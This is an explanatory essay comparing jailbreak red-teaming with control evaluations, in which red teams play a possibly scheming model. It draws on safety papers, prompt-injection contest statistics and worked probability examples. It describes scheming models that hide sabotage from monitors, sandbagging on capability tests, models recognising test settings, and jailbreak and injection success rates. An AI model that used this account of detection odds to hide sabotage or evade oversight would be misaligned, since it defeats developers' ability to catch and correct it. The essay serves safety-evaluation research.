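# Red Teams That Play the Model and Red Teams That Jailbreak It

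## What the two kinds of red-teaming test

Red-teaming tests a defence by having people act as an adversary. The attackers, or a system they direct, are the red team, and the people who build and run the defence are the blue team. The colours come from American war-gaming in the early 1960s, where red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later adopted the practice, with companies hiring teams to break into their networks and report how they got in. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use the term for two exercises with different adversaries. In jailbreak red-teaming, people act as malicious users and try to get forbidden help from a guarded model. In a control evaluation, a red team decides how the model itself behaves, and the developer tests whether the safeguards around the model would prevent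 harm.

The two exercises address different dangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable AI, separates risks partly by who has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The two can overlap, and the paper gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it. Still, the defences differ enough that developers plan for each separately.

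### A person against a guarded assistant

Most of the work of guarding an assistant starts after the model's initial training, when the developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. The developer trains it on demonstrations of good refusals, which the model learns to imitate, and on pairs of answers to the same request, one harmless and one harmful, with the harmless one labeled as better. A model that refused everything would pass any test of harmlessness but be useless, so the hard part is teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

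A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. Developers respond with adversarial training: they search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to behave correctly on those, and repeat. Shah and colleagues doubt that this will ever make a model fully robust. Researchers have spent a decade and written over 9,000 papers on the equivalent problem in image recognition, yet someone with full access to an image classifier can still easily find inputs that fool it.

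So developers add a second layer called a classifier, a separate program that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and estimates how likely it is that the user wants dangerous help. Some classifiers are small, need little compute and work from the model's internal activity; others are language models trained for this one job. If the estimate is high, the system can end the conversation or pass the request to a weaker model. A stricter setting catches more misuse but also blocks more people with innocent questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a defence of this kind against universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a guarded model to answer nearly any forbidden request in a domain. Developers have reason to fear these jailbreaks most, because a person with a serious project needs many answers and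 would otherwise have to find a new jailbreak for each.

In the procedure that Shah and colleagues set out for testing such an assistant, the developer starts with its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer picks an important assumption in that argument, for instance that the classifier detects whenever a user seeks information about a certain step in making a biological weapon. The red team then looks for a case the classifier misses. Working from a list of forbidden questions, a red-teamer types a request. If the assistant refuses or the classifier cuts the answer off, the red-teamer tries something else.

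When the model does return some text, somebody has to decide whether it would be useful to an attacker. This can be hard to judge, since a model can sound compliant while revealing very little. *Constitutional Classifiers* uses a rubric that lists the topics a full answer to each question would cover, and an answer has to address at least a set number of them. The grader also considers whether the answer uses the right terms in the right context and offers concrete steps, and gives weight to an incomplete answer that makes significant progress. If an answer passes, an assumption in the safety case has failed, and the developer then works out whether the argument still holds without it or whether the safeguard needs repair.

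Even if a red team finds nothing, a real attacker might succeed by putting in far more effort. To make up for this, Shah and colleagues recommend handicapping the defence, for example by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. Anthropic has used some outside testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a later version of the company's defence, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne, a company that connects firms with independent hackers, for supporting the human red-teaming. They also thank two government bodies (the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

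### A red team in the model's place

That exercise doesn't require the model to have goals of its own. A scheming model pursues its own goals while hiding this from its developers. Such a model would behave well under examination to avoid being caught, so good behaviour there is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming.

As of 2025, according to Shah and colleagues, nobody had a reliable method for assessing how misaligned a model is, so testers could not simply check whether a model was scheming. One idea is to stage a realistic situation in which a misaligned model would act differently from an aligned one. This works only if the model doesn't recognize the test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Staging also misses a model that misbehaves only in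 rare circumstances the testers never thought of. An experiment by Marks and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper recounts, offers some encouraging evidence. A red team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and several teams of investigators identified it without being told what it was. But they relied heavily on access to the model's training data, and the team without that access failed. The investigators also knew that there was something to find, which a developer with a new model does not.

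A developer could instead try to show that the model is too weak to do severe harm even if it wanted to. Shah and colleagues thought this argument was appropriate for the models of 2025 but warned that it might stop applying soon. The argument is also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, so a low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring only if the model was trying.

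The remaining option is to leave the question open. The developer classes the model as untrusted, meaning capable enough that scheming cannot be ruled out, and asks whether the safeguards would hold if it were scheming. The approach draws heavily on computer security, where a firm limits and logs what its employees can access without accusing any of them of theft. Scheming is also not the only reason to take the precaution. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals from a large funder of AI safety work, points out that someone could have poisoned the model's training data, or could plant malicious instructions in material the model reads while working.

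A control evaluation tests the precaution. The organisers first choose a set of tasks. Under Open Philanthropy's specification, these should resemble work that somebody would pay for and give a malicious model a chance to do harm. Writing software is a natural choice. The blue team decides what the model can access and who or what checks its output before anyone uses it. For example, a weaker model that the developer trusts might flag suspicious code.

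The red team then takes over the untrusted model by writing its instructions or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples), so that the model attempts a harmful side task while doing its job. Because the test can't involve real harm, the organisers agree on a stand-in, such as a hidden flaw in a program written for the test. The model then works through the tasks under the blue team's arrangement, and the organisers measure how much of the work was correct and how often the side task succeeded before the blue team caught it. They need both figures because a blue team that threw away everything the model wrote would be safe but useless, like an assistant that refuses every request.

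Designers can choose much of this. Open Philanthropy allows many definitions of victory within the general scheme, and even lets the same people play both sides. Shah and colleagues, who present the control evaluation as an extension of misuse red-teaming, say the designers have to justify which models they count as trusted and what affordances (access, information, tools and number of attempts) they give each team. A red team with few affordances will lose to almost any defence.

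The table below sets the two exercises next to each other.

| | Jailbreak red-teaming | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who the adversary is | A malicious user | The model itself, on the supposition that it is scheming |
| What the red team controls | The requests that reach the guarded model | The behaviour of the untrusted model, through instructions or fine-tuning |
| What counts as a win | A forbidden answer with enough correct substance to be of use | The stand-in for harm succeeds before the blue team catches the model |
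| What claim the result supports | Getting dangerous help out of this system takes at least a certain amount of effort | The safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were scheming |

Both claims in the bottom row are narrower than they may look. For jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that researchers do not yet know how to turn that difficulty into a figure for overall risk. The control claim is conditional. A blue team that wins every round has learned nothing about whether its model is scheming, and the result covers only attacks no better than those its red team came up with.

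### Human attackers in 2022

The two exercises have partly shared origins. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, in which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used human attackers to study alignment. They noted that most experimental work on aligning models had aimed at good average behaviour, in domains where no single action is catastrophic. They wanted to study settings where even one failure is too many, and defined such a setting by a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid once in use.

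The researchers chose a mild catastrophe to prevent, an injury to a fictional character. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. Contractors tried to write passages containing injuries that the classifier would let through, at first unaided and later with a software tool that helped them revise their attempts. The researchers then retrained the classifier on what the contractors found. Afterwards, attackers took about twice as long to get a passage through. The time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it.

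An ordinary test would have missed this improvement. In about 100,000 passages not written to deceive the classifier, the original and final versions each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. Failures were too rare for sampling to reveal the difference, which appeared only when people searched for failures. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the more robust classifiers, while the researchers, using the same tool against the same models, produced more blatant injuries. Robustness against the contractors therefore did not fully establish robustness against other attackers.

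Other researchers were studying harmful output at the same time, and the two groups knew each other. Redwood's acknowledgements include four of the Anthropic study's authors. For that study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with an assistant and tried to make it say something bad. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful, which gave the researchers training data and a second chance to catch a failure. At the end the worker rated the attempt from 0 to 4. About 35% of attacks succeeded by these ratings.

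One of the main findings was that models trained on human preferences became harder to red-team as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. That result comes from an automatic score of how harmful the replies were. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size, but they were not very reliable. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and when three reviewers reread a sample of the conversations, their agreement with the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The workers also had no evident expertise in chemistry or weapons, so nobody could be sure whether an alarming answer would have worked. The 2025 rubrics list required topics, so graders have to guess much less.

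The model was not an adversary in either project. The crowdworkers played bad users, and Redwood's story generator produced injuries because stories contain them. Ziegler later argued, in a line that Open Philanthropy quotes, that future projects should "change the task so that catastrophes require competence". Control evaluation, which Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood first set out, makes this change by having a red team play an untrusted model that is trying to get past its safeguards.

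## The view that control evaluation extends misuse red-teaming

Shah and colleagues write, "A control evaluation extends misuse red teaming to the misalignment setting." They use "misuse red teaming" broadly for tests in which people attack a model's safeguards as a malicious outsider would, including jailbreak red-teaming. In a control evaluation, the adversary is the model itself instead of an outsider, but the developer still tests its defences by having people try to beat them.

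The change is also smaller than it sounds, because a misuse red team can do more than type requests. Shah and colleagues list three routes by which an outsider could reach a dangerous capability: ordinary requests, a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, and theft of the model. A red team that tests the fine-tuning service is already altering the model's behaviour, much as a control red team does. It wants harmful answers from the altered model, whereas a control red team wants a model that will attack the system it works inside.

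Shah and colleagues also use nearly the same procedure in both halves of their plan. The misuse half includes a search for a false assumption in the safety case, and the misalignment half includes a similar search, called a "stress test". In a stress test, a red team starts from the safety argument for an alignment method, picks a property the argument depends on, and searches for a counterexample. The safety cases are also similar. If a model's hacking ability is too weak for a skilled person to cause harm with it, the model probably couldn't cause harm that way by itself either, so one set of tests can support both arguments. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer has to argue from its safeguards, and in both settings much of the evidence is a red team's failure to get past them.

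### Why both tests need a strong attacker

Average performance on typical inputs, as in Redwood's injury experiment, is a poor guide to what happens when somebody is trying to cause a failure. Both kinds of red-teaming therefore look for the worst case, which is the most damaging request a user could send or the most damaging thing the model could do under the blue team's arrangement. In a stress test, Shah and colleagues let the red team choose anything the safety argument doesn't specify. If a developer claims that a training method makes models honest but doesn't say what people will use the models for, the red team may look for any use in which the models lie. A control argument doesn't specify what the untrusted model will try, so the red team decides that.

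The focus on the worst case also affects how testers combine their results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences for image classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) suggest running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. A tester who reports only one of them will put the classifier's accuracy under attack at 50%, although an attacker who can choose between them for each image will reduce it to zero. Organisers of a control evaluation can combine results in the same way by counting a task as lost if any of the red team's attacks succeeds on it.

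Finding the worst case requires an attacker who adapts to the defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence, and limited only by the conditions under which the defender claims to be secure. If the defence then changes, the attacker has to take the new version into account. They compare a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on test data held out of training. A fixed collection of old attacks can't establish the worst case, because the defender may have built the defence around them. This reasoning applies to both adversaries, since a person with a serious project will keep adjusting to whatever blocks them, and a capable scheming model would presumably act on whatever it knew about its safeguards.

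An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A successful attack therefore counts against the defence no matter who carried it out. A failed attack could mean that the defence is good or that the red team is bad, and the score is the same either way. Shah and colleagues accept that stress tests are better at finding vulnerabilities than at giving guarantees, but they treat a failed search as some evidence of robustness if the searchers were well resourced and motivated.

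### Defences that passed their own tests

Much of the evidence that testing against weak attackers gives misleading results comes from image recognition. Researchers had known for several years that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and many were proposing defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the classifier, but seven relied on the same flaw. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially, under each paper's own conditions. Shah and colleagues, who use the episode as a lesson for alignment research, note that breaking the defences took only a few months.

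An attacker with full access to a classifier can calculate the gradient, which shows which small changes to an image would most increase the classifier's error. The standard attack makes a small change in that direction, recalculates, and repeats. The seven defences interfered with this calculation, some by design and others by accident. Some contained steps that have no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient differed from run to run, or passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The standard attack then failed, and the classifier looked robust. But images that could fool it still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them with better search methods.

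The defenders had generally tried to break their own work, and they failed mostly because they gave up too early. One team tested a randomised defence with a single-step attack, which tells an attacker little when each run points in a different direction. Another team's best attack left its classifier 32.8% accurate. The team dismissed a stronger attack, which would have covered more of the defence's random settings, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimised over the full range of settings and reduced the accuracy to zero. A third team ruled out an attack on its whole system because of the difficulty and the computation required, and claimed 46% accuracy in one setting. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

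In one case, the defenders' own results showed that their attack was faulty. Their classifier kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to it, but only 67% against images prepared using a different classifier. An attacker who knows more should never do worse than one who knows less. A stronger attack cut accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same kind of training achieves without the extra defence. Athalye and colleagues list several checks of this sort, including letting the attacker change the image without limit, since an attack that still fails on some images isn't working properly. Organisers of a control evaluation could similarly remove nearly all the safeguards and see whether the red team wins nearly every time. If it doesn't, its losses against the full defence are hard to interpret.

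Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the two defences without the flaw below the levels claimed in their papers. Both defences relied on adversarial training, and both papers included strong attacks. The claims were also modest. In Athalye and colleagues' summary, one classifier kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% under a weaker attack.

Defenders elsewhere had the same trouble. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers soon found most papers proposing defences to be wrong, in large part because security evaluation is difficult. It was becoming standard by then to ask for adaptive attacks, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive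 tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each one needs careful tuning to the defence.

Language models are closer to the subject of control. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that a third party plants in material the model reads). Most of the original papers reported that attacks almost never worked, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of those adapted to it. The defenders had typically tested with old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack software that they hadn't adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than the practice in image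 recognition a decade earlier. Their own automated attacks were effective, but human attackers found weaknesses that these missed.

Much of this record comes from a small group of very skilled attackers, since Carlini is an author of all four papers. Nasr and colleagues also chose their twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, and they warn that the success rates are not necessarily comparable, so I would not read the 90% figure as an estimate for defences in general. But the 2018 study took in nearly every paper of its kind at one conference, so selection is a weak explanation for its results. The small number of attackers also supports the view in one respect, because the same defences looked secure against some attackers and hopeless against others.

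### Hiring and paying the red team

Because so much depends on the attackers, a developer needs some way to justify its choice of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and who must show that its safeguards keep the risk low. The red team works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes to get them answered. One claim in the safety case is that the red-teamers are on average more competent than the novices, and have competitive resources and good incentives. If that is false, the recorded times will be too long and the assistant will look safer than it is.

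Clymer and colleagues wrote the checklist only for misuse, so applying it to a team that plays the model is an inference, but most of it seems to apply unchanged.

One such item is diversity among red-teamers, which Clymer and colleagues want so that the team explores enough different strategies. A control evaluation needs variety just as much because, although it may have only one model as its adversary, the organisers don't know which strategy that model would choose. The developer in the example gets some of its variety from a public bounty programme that pays anyone who gets past the safeguards. Such a programme would be harder to arrange for control, since outsiders would need to steer an untrusted model inside a copy of the developer's working environment.

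The rules on pay also carry over. Contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that depends on how much risk they uncover, while bounty hunters earn money only for success. The bonus has to reward avoiding detection as well as obtaining answers, so in the example, a red-teamer who does something that would get a real user's account banned has extra time added to their score. A control red team needs the same incentive, because its side task counts only if it succeeds before the blue team catches the model.

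Clymer and colleagues would bar red-teamers from owning equity in the developer, because shareholders gain when the company releases a model and finding a serious flaw could delay the release. This reasoning applies whether the red team plays a user or the model. It conflicts somewhat with Open Philanthropy's willingness to let the same people play both sides of a control evaluation, since someone who built a defence may want it to hold even without owning shares. Nasr and colleagues, however, tell academic researchers to attack their own defences by hand, because the designer is often in the best position to find the weaknesses. Both recommendations can be followed if the designers attack first and an independent team attacks last.

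As a further safeguard, the developer doesn't train its defences on the red team's attempts, apart from routine repairs that would also happen in real use. Otherwise the defences could become good at stopping only this red team. The final adaptive attack follows the same principle, and a blue team in a control evaluation should too.

The rule about hiring for skill still applies to control red teams, but meeting it takes much more evidence. The developer in the example chooses contractors for their technical record in getting past safeguards. They stand in for novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it is easy to find contractors who are more skilled. A control red team stands in for the model, which may be more capable than the contractors, and their past work can't show that they would plan an attack as well as it would. The developer also has to repeat the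 comparison for each new model. The relevant skill is partly different too. Someone who is good at getting a chatbot to answer forbidden questions may know little about the software work in which a control red team has to hide its side task.

Red-teamers who get bored stop looking for new attacks, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. This remedy only partly applies to control evaluations. It could work for the people on a control red team, although someone with a low total may have found the only attack that works on a certain task, and by the worst-case standard that person is worth keeping. The larger difficulty is that the model carries out much of the attack, and neither a bonus nor the threat of dismissal will make it try harder. Whether the model is attacking as well as it can is a question of elicitation, which the checklist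 doesn't address.

### What the view leaves unargued

Shah and colleagues link the misuse test to the control evaluation with the word "analogously" but do little to defend the analogy. They report no experiment showing that people who are good at misuse red-teaming are also good at red-teaming for control, or that a weak red team distorts a control evaluation as much as it distorted the tests of image classifiers. The defences in the historical record were all meant to stop harmful inputs from outside. The asymmetry between attacker and defender is a matter of logic and also holds for control, but how much error it causes there is an empirical question.

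The worst case is also less clear in a control evaluation. The image researchers could limit the attacker to changes of a fixed size, so everyone agreed on which attacks were allowed. Nasr and colleagues think defending language models already has more in common with computer security, where experts write specialised attacks by hand. In a control evaluation, the organisers also choose the stand-in for harm and the affordances. A red team could adapt perfectly to those rules even if the rules were a poor match for what a scheming model could do.

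Another gap concerns what the safeguards have to achieve. Clymer and colleagues treat time as a deterrent. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would need ten weeks to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards adds another five. A novice who would give up after twelve weeks no longer reaches that chance. Safeguards that a patient expert can always beat may therefore still lower the risk a good deal. It isn't obvious that time or money would limit a scheming model in the same way. The chance that the blue team catches it is a more natural limit, and has to be measured separately.

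Researchers are not split into opposed camps on this question. Shah and colleagues draw the analogy but still plan for the two dangers separately. Clymer works at Redwood Research, where control evaluation began, and the misuse safety case cites his essay *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats*, which suggests that ideas also pass from control evaluation to misuse work. The misuse safety case also contains a claim about scheming. It requires that the model behave the same way in testing as in real use, and Clymer and colleagues support this partly by arguing that the models of the time did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A researcher can accept these connections, and the need for strong adaptive attackers, and still put more weight on how differently a red team has to think when it plays the model.

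## The view that the two are different games

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) makes the most direct argument for keeping the two tests apart. In its 2025 guide for grant applicants, the funder writes that a control red team typically has to complete an act of sabotage before the blue team catches it, which makes the blue team's job "much easier than preventing prompt injection or jailbreaks". A jailbreak red team can usually fail openly any number of times and still win by getting one forbidden answer.

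This is a claim about the rules for winning, so it doesn't conflict with the case for strong, adaptive attackers. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the overview that goes with the guide, groups jailbreak research and control evaluations together as exercises in which a red team looks for cases where a system violates its safety specification. "Much easier" also doesn't mean easy, as the funder was especially interested in control settings where the blue team can't win with standard security measures alone and has to rely on oversight by people or other AI systems.

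The change in rules reverses the usual asymmetry between attacker and defender. If the developer will shut a model down after discovering sabotage, the developer needs to catch only one attempt, while the model has to hide every attempt until one succeeds.

### Attempts, feedback and the cost of detection

Public competitions show roughly how many attempts an attacker may get when there is no penalty for failure. The best figures come from prompt injection contests, where attackers can retry as freely as in most jailbreak tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with $40,000 in prizes in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier challenge in which almost 2,000 people made about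 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 62,000 succeeded, again about 3%. A blue team that stopped 97% of sabotage attempts and shut the model down after one failed attempt might do quite well. Attackers in the earlier challenge failed at a similar rate, but they could keep trying, so they still succeeded tens of thousands of times.

Attempts that carry no penalty help attackers more when they can learn from them. Participants in the 2026 contest saw how the model responded to each attempt and chose when to ask for a verdict. They asked on only about a quarter of their attempts, so they could use the rest as practice. An ordinary chatbot user gets similar information, because refusals appear immediately. Developers can reveal less by passing a suspicious user to a weaker model. Shah and colleagues note that this lets the developer keep collecting data about misuse, as long as the user doesn't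 react to the switch.

A scheming model may learn much less from a failure than a jailbreaker does. The blue team can discard suspicious work without telling the model, and the copy that produced it may not remember the attempt when it starts its next task. The people who play the model may be able to rehearse if the organisers allow it, but that doesn't mean a real model could.

The largest difference is what happens after detection. A jailbreaker whose conversation ends early loses a few minutes and can start another, but detection ends a control red team's attack. Outside a test, detection would also show the developer that the model will sabotage its work, which examining the model couldn't establish, and the developer could stop using every copy.

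A requirement to hide doesn't have this effect by itself. To win in the 2026 contest, an attack generally had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the model's final reply to the user. But a participant whose attack showed up in the reply lost nothing and could try again.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and don't come from any test. Suppose a jailbreaker has a 2% chance of success on each try and gets 100 tries for free. The chance that a single try fails is 0.98, so the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is

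1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

Now give a scheming model the same 2% chance of success on each try, but add a 20% chance that the blue team catches it, and have the developer shut it down at the first detection. On the other 78% of tries neither thing happens and the model goes again. It wins on the first try with probability 0.02, on the second with probability 0.78 × 0.02, on the third with probability 0.78² × 0.02, and so on. These terms add up to

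0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

The model is exactly as good at each try as the jailbreaker. It does worse overall because it gets between four and five tries on average before the game ends.

Both calculations assume that each try is independent of the earlier ones. The calculation for the model also assumes that a try cannot both succeed and be detected, so sabotage that the blue team catches in progress counts only as a detection. The model's game has no limit on tries, but a limit of 100 would make no visible difference, because the game is almost certain to end long before then.

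The model's chance of winning its game depends on the ratio between its chances of success and detection. Suppose a new safeguard reduces the chance of success from 2% to 0.2%, but the remaining attempts are subtler, so the chance of detection also falls, from 20% to 2%. The model still wins 9% of the time, though it takes longer. The same reduction in the chance of success would cut the jailbreaker's chance of winning from 87% to 18%. To judge its safeguards, a blue team therefore needs to know both how often sabotage succeeds and how often it catches the failed attempts.

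The developer also has to act on the attempts it catches. If it acts on only half of its detections, the chance that an attempt leads to a shutdown falls to 10%, and the model wins with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. If it acts on one detection in ten, the model wins half the time.

Even 9% would be terrible if success meant severe harm. The example helps compare the two games, but it is little evidence of whether a developer can win either one comfortably. Unlike a jailbreaker who can retry without penalty, a model that expects to be shut down if caught has a reason to wait for a good opportunity, so its attempts could be more likely to succeed than assumed here.

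### Repeated tries in practice

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%, respectively. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports a similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate was 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% with 15, compared with about 38% for 15 independent attempts.

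The likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. Early attempts succeed against the easy ones, and the attacker spends the later attempts on targets that may never give way. This lowers the attacker's chances in the worked example, but mostly for jailbreaks. Suppose the 2% is an average, with half the targets giving way on 4% of tries and the other half never giving way. The jailbreaker's chance of success falls from 87% to 49%. The scheming model's falls only from 9% to 8%, because it makes too few tries for the difference to matter much. The gap between the two games is smaller than in the simple calculation, but still wide.

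Learning would have the opposite effect, since an attacker who studies each failure should improve. The 2026 contest shows no clear sign of this. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the success rate stayed about the same. However, participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, so individual improvement might not show in the totals.

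The value of free attempts also depends on how robust the model is. Open Philanthropy wrote its guide in 2025, and in that year's large challenge the success rate on a subset of the data came close to 100% for most models within ten queries. Some newer models are far more robust. According to Schneier, attackers who had 15 attempts at Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers with 100 attempts would succeed about 13% of the time. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed a test assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded.

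If the chance per try had been even 0.1% and the tries independent, someone would almost certainly have succeeded. But this was one assistant with one secret, and more skilled attackers might have done better. "Much easier" is best read as describing the models of 2025. A developer gains less from being able to stop an attacker after a few attempts when each attempt has almost no chance of working.

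### One forbidden answer and sustained harm

The two games also differ in how much the attacker has to accomplish. Open Philanthropy asks applicants who study jailbreaks to look for "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues an undesirable goal. A model that hallucinates, misunderstands its instructions or gets confused during a harmless task doesn't qualify. The funder admits that the boundary isn't sharp, but it wants actions that serve some goal at several points in time or across variations in the situation. A coding agent that writes a security flaw into a program, but writes safe code when the task is slightly different, probably made a mistake. If it keeps writing flaws, each suited to the program it appears in, it is acting as though inserting them were its goal.

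The reason for this distinction is that making models more capable should eliminate most mistakes. There is no similar reason to expect competent violations to go away, since a model that gets better at pursuing goals could also get better at pursuing harmful ones.

Most jailbreak tests require less than control evaluations do. The red-teamer has to make the model comply instead of refusing, and succeeds as soon as the answer appears. For the answer to cause harm, a person has to supply the planning and patience. In a control evaluation, the model has to supply both, and it must carry out its side task while doing its ordinary job well enough to avoid suspicion.

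Every extra step gives the blue team another chance to catch the model. Suppose that harm in the worked example takes three equally difficult successes instead of one. The model's chance of reaching three before the first detection is (1/11)³, or about 1 in 1,300. The jailbreaker, who gets 100 tries regardless of detection, still succeeds three times about 32% of the time. In practice the jailbreaker might do much better, because a universal jailbreak would produce the remaining answers with almost no extra effort. A model whose first success weakened the safeguards would gain a similar advantage, so the 1 in 1,300 figure holds only if the blue team is as alert at the third step as at the first.

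The demand for competence doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of test. Open Philanthropy also demands it of jailbreak research, and cites experiments in which jailbroken agents competently pursued goals that users had given them. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe required some competence. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out one particular harmful action, so confusing the agent wasn't enough. But the agent acted for only a single turn of the conversation, which left no room for a plan that unfolds over days.

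The funder prefers research on inputs that accidentally trigger bad behaviour, because it cares more about what models do when nobody is attacking them. A jailbreak that contains a harmful request is weak evidence about that, since the user supplies the goal. A control evaluation is no better, because the red team supplies the goal. Both can show that a model can competently pursue a harmful goal, but not that it would adopt one by itself.

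### When jailbreakers can lose their accounts

Outside a test, jailbreaking can have consequences for the user. Some developers ban users who break their rules, and Shah and colleagues suggest penalising the attempt to get around safeguards in itself. They compare this to banking law. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments to avoid being reported, and lawmakers then made the splitting itself a crime.

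Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* expands this idea into a full reply to the view that jailbreakers can fail without consequence. It describes how a company could sell access to a model with dangerous knowledge of biology even if skilled users could jailbreak it. Customers would have to prove their identity. Automated monitors would check their queries, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found someone seeking help with a biological weapon, the company would permanently ban them and inform the FBI. It would also ban anyone it caught trying to jailbreak the model.

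This works on the assumption that dangerous help takes many queries, probably hundreds. In the essay's example, the company can afford to have experts read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and the monitors pick out a given harmful query just 5% of the time. A user who needs 100 such queries has a 0.95^100 chance, or about 0.6%, of finishing unnoticed. The company therefore catches about 99.4% of these users in time, even though its monitors miss 95% of harmful queries. Under these rules the jailbreaker is in a worse position than the scheming model in the worked example, which had to succeed only once.

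Redwood Research would test the arrangement much as a control evaluation tests its safeguards. A red team of biologists and language-model experts would try to get perhaps 50 varied harmful queries through, and the arrangement would pass only if they were very likely to be caught. This jailbreak test uses a control evaluation's condition for winning, which suggests that the two games differ at least as much in the developer's rules as in who the adversary is.

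The reply is weaker when causing harm takes fewer queries. The essay raises the possibility that between one and 30 very good answers would be enough. Redwood Research doubts that such use would help much with a weapon, but says the argument may depend on this. With a 5% chance of catching a user on each query, the company would catch them within 30 queries about 79% of the time, but within ten queries only about 40%.

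The number of attackers also matters. If 200 people each made the 100-query attempt, the chance that at least one of them escaped notice would be about 70%. The essay proposes setting a limit in advance, so that the company would have to close the service or make detection substantially more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build weapons with its models. The essay also concedes that bans may not work well against cybercriminals, because a company may not be able to demand identity documents from everyone who uses its main service. A company also cannot ban someone who has downloaded a model and runs it privately.

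The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues also bans users, but in stages. It temporarily suspends users who make repeated suspicious requests, warns and then bans those who continue, and reports egregious cases to the authorities. It also updates its safeguards every 24 hours using jailbreaks it has discovered, so once it discovers one user's method, that method may soon stop working for everyone else.

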